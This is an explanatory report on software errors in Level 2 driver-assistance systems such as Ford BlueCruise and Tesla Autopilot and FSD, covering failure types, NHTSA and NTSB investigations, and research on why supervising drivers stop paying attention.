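# Software errors in driver-assistance systems and whether attention safeguards prevent the crashes

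## What driver-assistance systems do and what they leave to the driver

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver of danger or do part of the steering, braking and accelerating, while the driver stays responsible for the car. Some act only briefly, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision appears imminent and the driver has not braked enough. Others run for a whole journey. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, and lane centering steers to keep the car between its lane markings. When a car uses both together, the driver can cover long stretches of highway without touching the pedals or, in some models, the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot combine these two features.

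A driver using a driver-assistance system still has to watch the road, watch how the car responds to it, and step in when the response is wrong. Drivers using these systems tend to stop watching, so carmakers add attention safeguards, which are features meant to keep the driver watching and ready to intervene. How much those safeguards can achieve depends on what the systems leave to the driver.

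### Where Level 2 sits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, which publishes engineering standards. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 1, the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation, it does both at once, and the driver must supervise it at all times. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, and the person in the driver's seat may do something else as long as they can take over when needed.

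Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who has to detect a hazard but changes little about how the car moves. At Level 2, the system controls the car's motion, but the driver must still monitor the surroundings and respond to what happens in them, according to the table of levels in ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on hazards that arise without any breakdown (ISO, 2022). *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the Level 2 rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, likewise states that a Level 2 system transfers none of the driver's responsibility. Only systems at Level 3 and above may let the driver disengage, under the same regulation.

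A driver-assistance system can allow hands-free driving and still be Level 2. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E after two fatal crashes in early 2024. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the car's BlueCruise system had one mode that required hands on the wheel and another that did not, and both were Level 2. A camera tracked the driver's gaze in both modes, and the hands-on mode also used a sensor for force on the steering wheel. According to SAE's public chart of the levels, printed in SAE Update (2022), people using such features are driving even with their feet off the pedals and "must constantly supervise these support features".

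### The loop, and the driver outside it

A Level 2 system drives by repeating a cycle of sensing, recognizing, planning and acting many times a second. For sensing, the Mach-E used a radar behind the center of the front bumper, four shorter-range radars at the corners, a camera at the top of the windshield, and a detailed road map with satellite positioning.

Recognition turns those signals into a list of things on the road, such as lane lines, a truck or a speed-limit sign. Ford's software combines the radar and camera data, which engineers call fusion. Radar measures the speed of a moving object well, but it also picks up echoes from overpasses and bridge abutments, which can look like a stationary object in the lane. So the car's response depends on the software's estimate of how likely an object is to be a hazard.

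The planning step then sets a path and a speed to keep the car centered in its lane, hold the speed the driver chose, and keep the gap to the vehicle in front. The system then sends commands to the steering, the brakes and the motor. The sensors read the new situation and the loop repeats.

An error early in this loop can pass through the later steps undetected. If recognition drops a stopped car from its list, the planning step treats the lane as empty and holds speed, which would be correct if the lane were empty. Every later step works properly, and the car drives toward the stopped car without slowing.

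SAE's definition of Level 2, as the NTSB summarizes it, makes the driver responsible for detecting both hazards and automation failures. A hazard, such as a ladder in the lane or brake lights ahead, is visible on the road. An automation failure often appears only as the absence of an expected action, as when the car should have begun slowing and has not. To catch that, a driver needs some sense of when the system normally brakes and has to realize quickly that it is late. The NTSB describes the driver's main role under partial automation as monitoring, and its earlier investigations found drivers prone to over-relying on the system and neglecting that role.

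### The conditions a system is meant for

Every Level 2 system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions in which it is meant to work. On the Mach-E, hands-free BlueCruise was meant for certain limited-access highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, at up to 80 mph and with visible markings on both sides of the lane. The hands-on mode was not restricted by road type and worked at up to 113 mph. A work zone alone did not end hands-free operation, but closed or narrowed lanes usually did.

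A Level 2 system may not handle every hazard inside its operating domain. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving, yet hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, the cruise control would not brake for a stationary car in the lane, even on an approved road in approved conditions.

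Ford chose the 65 mph cutoff deliberately. At high speed, the system has to detect obstacles from farther away, where the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The reasoning is defensible, but the owner's manual did not mention the cutoff. Drivers had to infer it from general warnings, such as the statement that adaptive cruise control is not a collision warning or avoidance system.

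### Faults, limits and silence

A driver-assistance system can fail because of a software fault or a performance limit. A software fault is code that does not do what its designers intended, including errors introduced by an update. For example, an update might leave the cruise control using an old reading of the distance ahead, so that the car follows a truck at half the gap the engineers specified. A performance limit is a situation the system cannot handle even though it is working as designed, such as the Mach-E holding 70 mph toward a stopped car.

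The industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for malfunctions of the electronics and software, and another, ISO 21448, for what ISO calls functional insufficiencies. These include gaps in the specification, such as having no instructions for an unusual road sign, and limits in ability, such as a sensor with too little range. ISO also counts the weaknesses of algorithms based on artificial intelligence as functional insufficiencies.

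Having two standards makes the border between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults look firmer than it is. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. "Working as designed" means doing what the designers intended, and if they never thought about the unusual sign, they had no intention for the system to match. A driver whose car has just ignored the sign will probably call that a bug, though an engineer may call it a gap in the specification.

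A failure, whether it began as a fault or as a limit, can also be announced or silent. In an announced failure, the system detects the problem and alerts the driver. For example, when ice covers a sensor, a warning lights up and the steering assistance fades out. In a silent failure, the system neither detects the problem nor signals it. In the Philadelphia crash, a Mach-E on BlueCruise approached a stationary car at about 72 mph, and the car's records show no braking. The Mach-E gave the driver no sign of a problem before the last 0.2 seconds, when the software requested a collision warning. The NTSB could not establish whether that warning sounded.

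UNECE's regulation is stricter about detecting failures than about detecting the limits of a system's abilities, which it calls system boundaries. A Level 2 system must be able to detect failures that affect safe operation, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, and give the driver at least a visual signal. For system boundaries, the regulation says only that the system "shall aim to" detect them, a phrase UNECE reserves for things that a manufacturer cannot always achieve. If a system cannot detect one of its declared boundaries, the manufacturer must document this and persuade the approval authority that it does not compromise safe operation. A system can therefore lawfully reach a limit without warning the driver. This approach reflects UNECE's expectation that the driver is always in control, because Level 2 systems are not built to handle every situation.

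### Who can do what about it

Five organizations with different powers come up often in this field. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and can order a manufacturer to recall cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and issues recommendations, which regulators and carmakers may decline to follow. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the regulations that national authorities use to approve new models, and it is still revising its rule for Level 2 systems. According to the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a working group had amendments under review for its May 2026 session. One would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests and rates cars for buyers. The Insurance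 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also rates cars and studies crash rates.

In NHTSA's view, the limits of a driver-assistance system can amount to a safety defect even if its software has no errors. Its guidance on automated safety technologies (NHTSA, 2016) relies on a 1975 appeals-court ruling in a case against General Motors, which lets the agency find a defect from a part's record of failures without explaining the engineering cause. Failures caused by owners' misuse also count if the misuse was foreseeable. NHTSA applied this reasoning to partial automation, saying that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets the driver give up control but fails to allow for an inattentive driver who must suddenly take it back. The guidance explains how the agency interprets its powers but does not have the force of law.

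Manufacturers tend to start from the driver's duty to supervise. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of radar and camera systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed, and that it weighed false detections the same way as the rest of the industry. By this account, the systems did not malfunction. The NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, but it also listed contributing factors, which were the system's inability to detect the stopped car in one crash and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise in the other.

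Tesla's recall of December 2023 shows the same disagreement. After investigating Autopilot, NHTSA concluded that the system combined strong control over the car with weak checks on how drivers used it. Tesla agreed to a recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which gives Tesla's account. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* (2023), Tesla promised extra controls and alerts to encourage drivers to meet their "continuous supervisory responsibility". NHTSA found a weakness in the product, while Tesla wrote of drivers misusing it. The remedy was new software, although the complaint concerned the system's design rather than a coding error.

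People argue over whether to call a failure a fault or a limit partly because the label affects what happens next. Someone has to repair the code if it is a fault, but people disagree about whether a limit calls for a redesign, a clearer warning in the manual, or nothing. Often there isn't enough evidence to tell which it was. No US rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing, and in the Philadelphia crash the BlueCruise module had kept only the last two seconds of data.

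A driver has the same distance in which to react whether the car keeps its speed toward a stopped vehicle because of a bad update or because of a design rule. In its analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA found that when a disengaged driver met a situation beyond the system's abilities, the outcome was often severe because neither the driver nor the system reacted properly.

### From error to crash

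A system error does not cause a crash on its own. In an ISO example, a Level 2 highway assistant has a camera that detects inattentive drivers. Some condition on the road causes the assistant to steer a wrong path, the driver is not paying attention and does not correct it in time, and another condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention. Harm occurs in the example only when all of these happen together. An attentive driver, or a working camera and an early enough warning, would have prevented it. ISO calls the driver's lapse "indirect misuse" because inattention does not cause the wrong steering but keeps the driver from correcting it.

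When a driver-assistance system makes an error, the driver has to notice it, decide whether to brake or steer, and act. The error is much easier to notice if the system announces it. Otherwise, the driver can rely only on the view through the windshield and the feel of the car, and may lose more time wondering whether the system is about to respond. Attention safeguards can help the driver notice and respond sooner, but they do not prevent the system's error, and they help only if enough time remains once the driver looks up.

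If the driver does nothing, automatic emergency braking may still slow the car. It is a separate function, but on the Mach-E it used the same camera and radar as the cruise control, and a driver could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise.

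## How driver-assistance software fails

US investigators repeatedly find the same kinds of failure in driver-assistance systems. A car may fail to respond to a stopped vehicle, brake when nothing is in the way, keep going when its cameras can no longer see the road, steer to the wrong place, or stop assisting while the driver still relies on it. These failures begin at different steps in the loop of sensing, recognition, planning and action, and some are much easier for a driver to notice than others.

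### Missed stationary vehicles

A stopped car is one of the hardest things on a highway for driver-assistance software to handle, partly because radar measures the same closing speed for everything that stands still. When the car using the software is travelling at 70 mph, a stopped car, a sign and a bridge over the road all close at 70 mph. A truck ahead doing 60 mph stands out because it closes at only 10 mph. Many automotive radars also measure height poorly, so an overpass and a car parked beneath it can produce similar echoes.

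The software needs the camera to confirm what the radar has detected. Recognizing a vehicle on camera is difficult at long range and harder at night, when an unlit car may be only a few dark pixels. The software combines data from both sensors to score its confidence that each object is a real hazard, and the car responds only if the score passes a threshold. According to the NTSB, the Mach-E's forward collision warning could sound on radar data alone if the object was moving, but its automatic emergency braking needed both radar and camera data and a high level of confidence.

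Classifying an object in time is harder at higher speeds because the car has to start braking earlier. If adaptive cruise control slows the car at 3 meters per second squared, which passengers would find firm but not alarming, the car needs about 220 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 535 feet from 70 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to classify the object from more than twice as far away.

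Traffic can shorten the view further, because a car ahead can hide a stopped vehicle until that car changes lanes. The software then has to respond to a stationary object at close range. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes, another car swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before the Mach-E hit it.

To avoid braking for false alarms, Ford also set its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at 65 mph or more, however high the confidence score. This rule does not apply if the sensors tracked the vehicle ahead as it braked to a halt. Below 65 mph, the cruise control may still not respond, because the detection must meet the confidence threshold. It may also ignore a stationary vehicle while the car is making a sudden lane change.

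The car gives the driver no sign that it handles stopped cars differently from moving traffic, which it has probably slowed for many times on the same trip. The owner's manual left out the cutoff. It gave the car's maximum speed as the upper limit at which the collision warning and emergency braking could detect both moving and stationary vehicles, and it warned that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night. An owner who read both passages could reasonably have concluded that the car would respond to a lit, stopped car at 70 mph.

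After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation write guidelines for partial automation, including maximum operating speeds based on what the whole system can do. Setting such a limit for the Mach-E would have shown that its hands-free driving limit was higher than the cruise control's 65 mph cutoff.

Removing the radar eliminates the confusing echoes, but the cameras must then recognize the stopped vehicle alone. Teslas have struck parked emergency vehicles for years, on both older and newer software. In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the car's driver assistance on. Investigators had not confirmed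 that from the car's data, so the crash is not yet evidence of a software failure.

### Braking without cause

If the confidence threshold is too low, the car brakes for things that are not hazards, a problem drivers call phantom braking. A car that brakes hard on an open highway may be hit from behind, and a driver who has had a few of these false alarms may switch the feature off.

Raising the threshold for braking reduces needless braking but makes the software miss more real obstacles. In a hypothetical example, a fleet's sensors detect 10,000 harmless stationary objects, such as signs and bridges, and 10 cars stopped in the lane over a million highway miles. With a low threshold, the software brakes for 200 of the harmless objects and misses one stopped car. With a high threshold, it brakes for 10 of the harmless objects and misses five stopped cars. A design that ignores stationary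 objects altogether, as Ford's cruise control does above 65 mph, never brakes needlessly for them but misses all 10 cars.

Suppose also that one in 1,000 needless brakings causes a rear-end crash, and that every car the software misses leads to a crash unless the driver steps in. The expected number of crashes then depends on how well drivers watch the road.

| Design | Needless brakings | Stopped cars missed | Crashes if drivers catch 99% of misses | Crashes if drivers catch 80% of misses |
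|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 200 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| High threshold | 10 | 5 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
| Ignore stationary objects | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

With attentive drivers, the high threshold is the safest of the three designs, and even ignoring stationary objects is safer than the low threshold. With drivers who fail to catch one miss in five, the order reverses and the low threshold is safest. The low and high thresholds are equally safe when drivers fail to catch about 5 percent of misses. Other numbers would move that point, but inattention always makes a missed car more dangerous, while the danger of needless braking depends mostly on the traffic behind. The table also treats all crashes as equally severe. Hitting a stopped car at 70 mph is usually worse than being struck by a following driver who has already begun to brake, which favors the low threshold.

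Ford's argument about false alarms is therefore sound if drivers are watching, but much weaker if they are not. Better sensors or recognition would reduce both false alarms and missed cars at the same threshold, because the system would distinguish cars from signs more reliably.

A software fault can also cause phantom braking, whatever the threshold. In October 2021, Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3, a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, to a limited group of owners. Some of their cars soon began to give false collision warnings or brake unexpectedly. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla traced the problem to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which could occur when the car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks processing video on one chip then ran irregularly and could compute a negative speed for another vehicle. As a result, a nearby car driving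 normally could appear to be on a collision course and trigger emergency braking.

Tesla withdrew the version within about a day, sent out a corrected one within days, and recalled 11,704 cars. It reported no crashes or injuries. This was a software fault in the strict sense, since nobody at Tesla intended the chips to lose contact. An update had put the fault into thousands of cars at once.

### Sensors that degrade unnoticed

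Cameras can lose a clear view of the road while the rest of the system keeps running. Low sun washes out part of the image, and fog or dust flattens the contrast. The recognition software still lists objects from the poor image, but it may miss some, so an empty list can mean either an empty road or a car that the cameras cannot detect. To tell these apart, the car needs degradation detection, software that judges whether the car's sensors still provide a clear enough view. If they don't, the car should warn the driver in time.

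The fullest public record of this problem is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone and also works on city streets, where it makes turns and responds to traffic signals. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added degradation detection through a software update.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more technical stage that usually precedes either a recall or the case being closed. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more incidents. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system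 failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In each of the further crashes identified through Tesla's answers to the agency, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning just before impact barely helps the driver. NHTSA wrote in its later letter to Tesla that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to act.

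The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024. The next day Tesla began work on an improved version of its degradation detection. The timing suggests that the report prompted the work, although NHTSA did not say so. Tesla later told the agency that the improved version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Electrek, a news site sharply critical of Tesla's camera-only approach, took this in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* as an admission that the update would not have helped in most cases. That goes slightly beyond Tesla's words, but Tesla's own estimate shows no clear benefit in the other six crashes. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

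Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, and people driving unaided also crash in glare and fog. NHTSA believes the count may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced another remedy, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA requested test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. Even if the feature works as Tesla claims, it may help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

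In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize the obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver who isn't looking at the screen will miss the alert. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, such as too many unnecessary alerts, and NHTSA asked for the studies behind the decision.

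Degradation detection involves the same trade-off as braking. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed warnings but produces more warnings about conditions the cameras could have handled. NHTSA requested counts of correct and incorrect detections, the thresholds Tesla used, and every change Tesla had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless slowing they cause. This information could show whether Tesla accepted more missed warnings in exchange for a smoother ride.

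The agency also wants to know what owners expect of the system. It listed public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether they were accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash records, software changes, driver alerts and the reduction of false detections. NHTSA has not published these answers. In mid-October, Digital Trends still described the engineering analysis as under way. Electrek reports that such analyses typically take up to 18 months, which would put a decision around September 2027.

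### Steering onto the wrong path

Driver-assistance software can detect the road well enough and still steer the car along the wrong path. To keep a car in its lane, the software must identify which painted lines mark the lane. Where a lane splits, or where old paint is fainter than the lines beside it, the software may follow the wrong pair, steering the car smoothly and precisely along a path that leads out of the lane.

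On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was traveling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. It was approaching a left exit, where a paved wedge between the ramp and the through lanes ends at a concrete barrier. About seven seconds before the crash, the car began to steer left, and it entered the wedge as if it were a lane. There was no longer a slower car ahead, so the cruise control accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph, toward the speed the driver had set. The car hit the barrier's crash cushion, which an earlier crash had crushed, and the driver died.

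In its 2020 report, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car into the wedge because of limits in its vision software and had not alerted the driver. The collision warning did not sound, and the emergency braking did not activate. The driver did not brake or steer away, and the NTSB found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Before the crash, he had told family members that Autopilot had steered toward the same barrier on earlier trips. He had evidently been watching on those trips and corrected the error, but knowing about it did not prevent the crash when he was distracted.

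When the software steers along a wrong path, the driver can notice the steering wheel turning and the car moving sideways. Whether the driver has enough time to react depends on the maneuver. In Mountain View the car took several seconds to reach the barrier, but a lane change into oncoming traffic can leave much less time.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into maneuvers of that kind, covering about 2.9 million cars with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of the reports, the car either entered an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic, for example during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line. In others, it went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

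NHTSA learned of six of the red-light incidents through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. All six were collisions with other vehicles in the intersection, and four caused injuries. In at least some cases, the car seems to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven on. This error is hard to supervise because a driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect it to start again. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix it there.

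Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA is therefore asking whether some of the actions of Tesla's FSD "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come unexpectedly. If an error develops faster than an attentive person can respond, more attention will not prevent the crash. By December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and four media reports. It told Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

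Until Tesla's answers are public, the evidence is mostly drivers' allegations, and some drivers may have misremembered what the car did or whether FSD was on. A rate can't be calculated from the reports alone, but NHTSA has asked for the miles driven with FSD on and off, which would make that possible.

The investigation has moved slowly. Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but two extensions gave it until March 9 to deliver video and crash data, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). NHTSA (2026) then gave Tesla until April 13 to answer the question about software changes. Tesla said it needed the time because of the volume of data it had to review. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency and the company had held a series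 of meetings about the investigation. NHTSA has not announced an upgrade to an engineering analysis.

In a crash reported in October 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was on, but that the published record was redacted. More detailed data are needed to determine whether the software steered the car across the median, because the driver may have turned the wheel or the car may have left the road for some other reason.

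Version 15 of Tesla's FSD, which started to reach early users in November 2026, includes a live display of the car's planned actions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The display might give a driver a moment's notice of a wrong turn, but the driver would have to look at a screen when the road needs attention. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in what it calls the critical intervention rate for the new version, but no independent test supports that figure so far.

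### Unnoticed disengagement and mode confusion

Sometimes the software works as intended but the driver misunderstands what it is doing. Partial automation has separate functions for steering and speed, and one can stop while the other continues. If lane centering stops but cruise control stays on, the car still holds its speed and its distance from traffic, so it feels much the same until the road curves and the car doesn't follow it.

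Drivers can switch off automatic steering without meaning to. On Teslas with Autopilot, turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but could leave the cruise control on. A driver who nudged the wheel to avoid a pothole might assume that the car had gone back to steering itself. In its analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA counted 111 cases in which the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off automatic steering. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, one risk it listed was that drivers might not recognize that the feature had cancelled or had never been on.

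Systems with several modes can also confuse drivers. If the driver of a Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise pressed the accelerator and went above 80 mph, the system automatically switched to the hands-on mode. The car kept steering, and the instrument panel showed a different icon. A driver who missed the icon could drive with no hands on the wheel for 15 seconds, or a third of a mile at 80 mph, before the first visual warning.

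The icon also didn't show which settings were active. Hands-free BlueCruise could run with automatic emergency braking on or off, and with either ordinary cruise control or Ford's Intelligent version, which adjusts to posted speed limits. Counting both BlueCruise modes, that makes eight combinations, and they behave differently. In a work zone with a lower speed limit but no closed or narrowed lanes, BlueCruise slowed for the new limit only with the Intelligent version on. Emergency braking came back on each time the driver started the car, so the settings could differ from one trip to the next. The NTSB found that none of the car's records captured whether the Intelligent version was on, so investigators may not be able to tell after a crash either.

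Drivers can also change what the system does by pressing the accelerator. A Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the NTSB found that he had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The pedal data show that the driver controlled the car's speed, but not whether he was confused about the mode, mistook one pedal for the other or meant to accelerate.

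### How much warning each failure gives

Of the five failures, an unnoticed disengagement usually comes with the most warning. When assistance ends, the car changes an icon, and many models also sound a tone. Drivers can miss these signals, but on a straight road they may have a few seconds to realize that the car is no longer steering.

Braking without cause ranks next. It comes without warning, but the driver feels it immediately and can usually override it by pressing the accelerator, while the driver behind has less time to react.

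When the software chooses a wrong path, the driver can notice the error only once the maneuver begins. The wheel's movement is a clear signal to a driver whose hands are on it but a weak one to a driver looking at a phone. The time left to react ranges from several seconds, as in the Mountain View crash, to almost none.

Degraded sensors rank fourth, even though Tesla built an alert for this condition. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the alert came too late or not at all. Even without an alert, drivers can usually see glare or fog that blinds a camera, but they cannot know how much of it the cameras can tolerate.

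Drivers get the least warning when the software misses a stationary vehicle, because the car just holds its speed, as it would on an empty road. A collision warning may still sound, but the software may request it too late to help, as in the Philadelphia crash. To notice the failure earlier, the driver has to recognize where the car should already be slowing. At 70 mph, with the firm braking assumed earlier, that point is about 535 feet from the stopped car, and nothing on the dashboard marks it.

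## Why drivers stop watching

Drivers who use partial automation stop checking on it for three reasons. Attention declines when people monitor a system and little happens. Trust grows with every trip without trouble, and drivers who trust the system check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. Some drivers also choose to use the freed time to eat or look at their phones.

Each cause should produce a different pattern of inattention in a car. If attention is running down, it should fall during a drive and recover after a stop, whereas complacency should build over many trips. A driver who has decided to read messages can start as soon as the system is on. The causes also reinforce each other, since boredom makes a phone more tempting and trust makes picking it up feel safe.

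### Bainbridge's ironies

Psychologists described the problem decades before Level 2 cars existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to handle abnormal conditions. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, whether or not these make a sensible job. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

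Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting and then waiting to see the result. The operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must act at once lacks that understanding. A takeover also usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

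Bainbridge thought people could not monitor automatic systems effectively. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and operators will not do so after a long period in which everything has worked. Making operators keep a log of readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

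The operator may also be unable to judge the computer's work, because a company installs automatic control to do the job better than a person and then asks a person to check it. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

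Drivers have more to watch on the road than control-room operators have on a row of steady dials. Most drivers also still steer by hand on some trips, so their skills probably fade less. But they get little training, have no supervisor, and have far less time to respond. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. A Level 2 car leaves many such failures to the driver.

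### The strain of watching

In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps as the session went on but still detected some, so Bainbridge's word "impossible" is a little strong.

People may stop watching because monitoring is hard work that drains their capacity. Grier and colleagues (2003) favored this explanation over the common one that bored people drift off. They pointed to earlier experiments in which people reported worse moods, restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches as a long watch went on. If they are right, telling drivers to concentrate harder has limited use, because monitoring already drains drivers who are trying to concentrate. Such drivers may still be facing forward, and some drivers have crashed while looking at the road.

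### Trust after a run without trouble

Complacency is hard to isolate on the road because a driver who misses something may be tired, distracted or unlucky. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, isolated it in a laboratory. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

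*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the routine caught the same number each time, 14 for half of them and nine for the other half. For the rest, it switched between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

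At first, the two groups detected failures about equally well. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the varying one. In the 1992 account, the varying group's detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth ten-minute block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the varying group.

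Participants whose software missed seven malfunctions in every 16 did about as badly as those whose software missed two. This suggests they weren't just sensibly focusing on the tasks that needed attention and leaving the gauges to software that mostly worked, since those with the worse software should then have watched more closely. The team's explanation was that people form an early opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop revising it.

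Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They became complacent only when other tasks competed for their attention. The researchers assigned those tasks in the simulation, but drivers can choose their own.

A controlled comparison like this shows that consistent automation can make people worse at catching its errors within half an hour, but not how often drivers will miss one. Nobody in the simulation was in danger, and fear of crashing may keep real drivers more alert. But even the better routine failed every five minutes, whereas a car in the hypothetical fleet used earlier to compare braking thresholds met a stopped vehicle once in 100,000 miles, or about once in 1,500 hours at 65 mph. A driver who has gone that long without a failure has had little reason to doubt the system.

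### Where drivers look

*The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) used in-car video to study ten people who drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their commute along a busy interstate, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so were their longest runs of glances away from the road. The researchers were concerned about these occasional long looks, which an average can hide.

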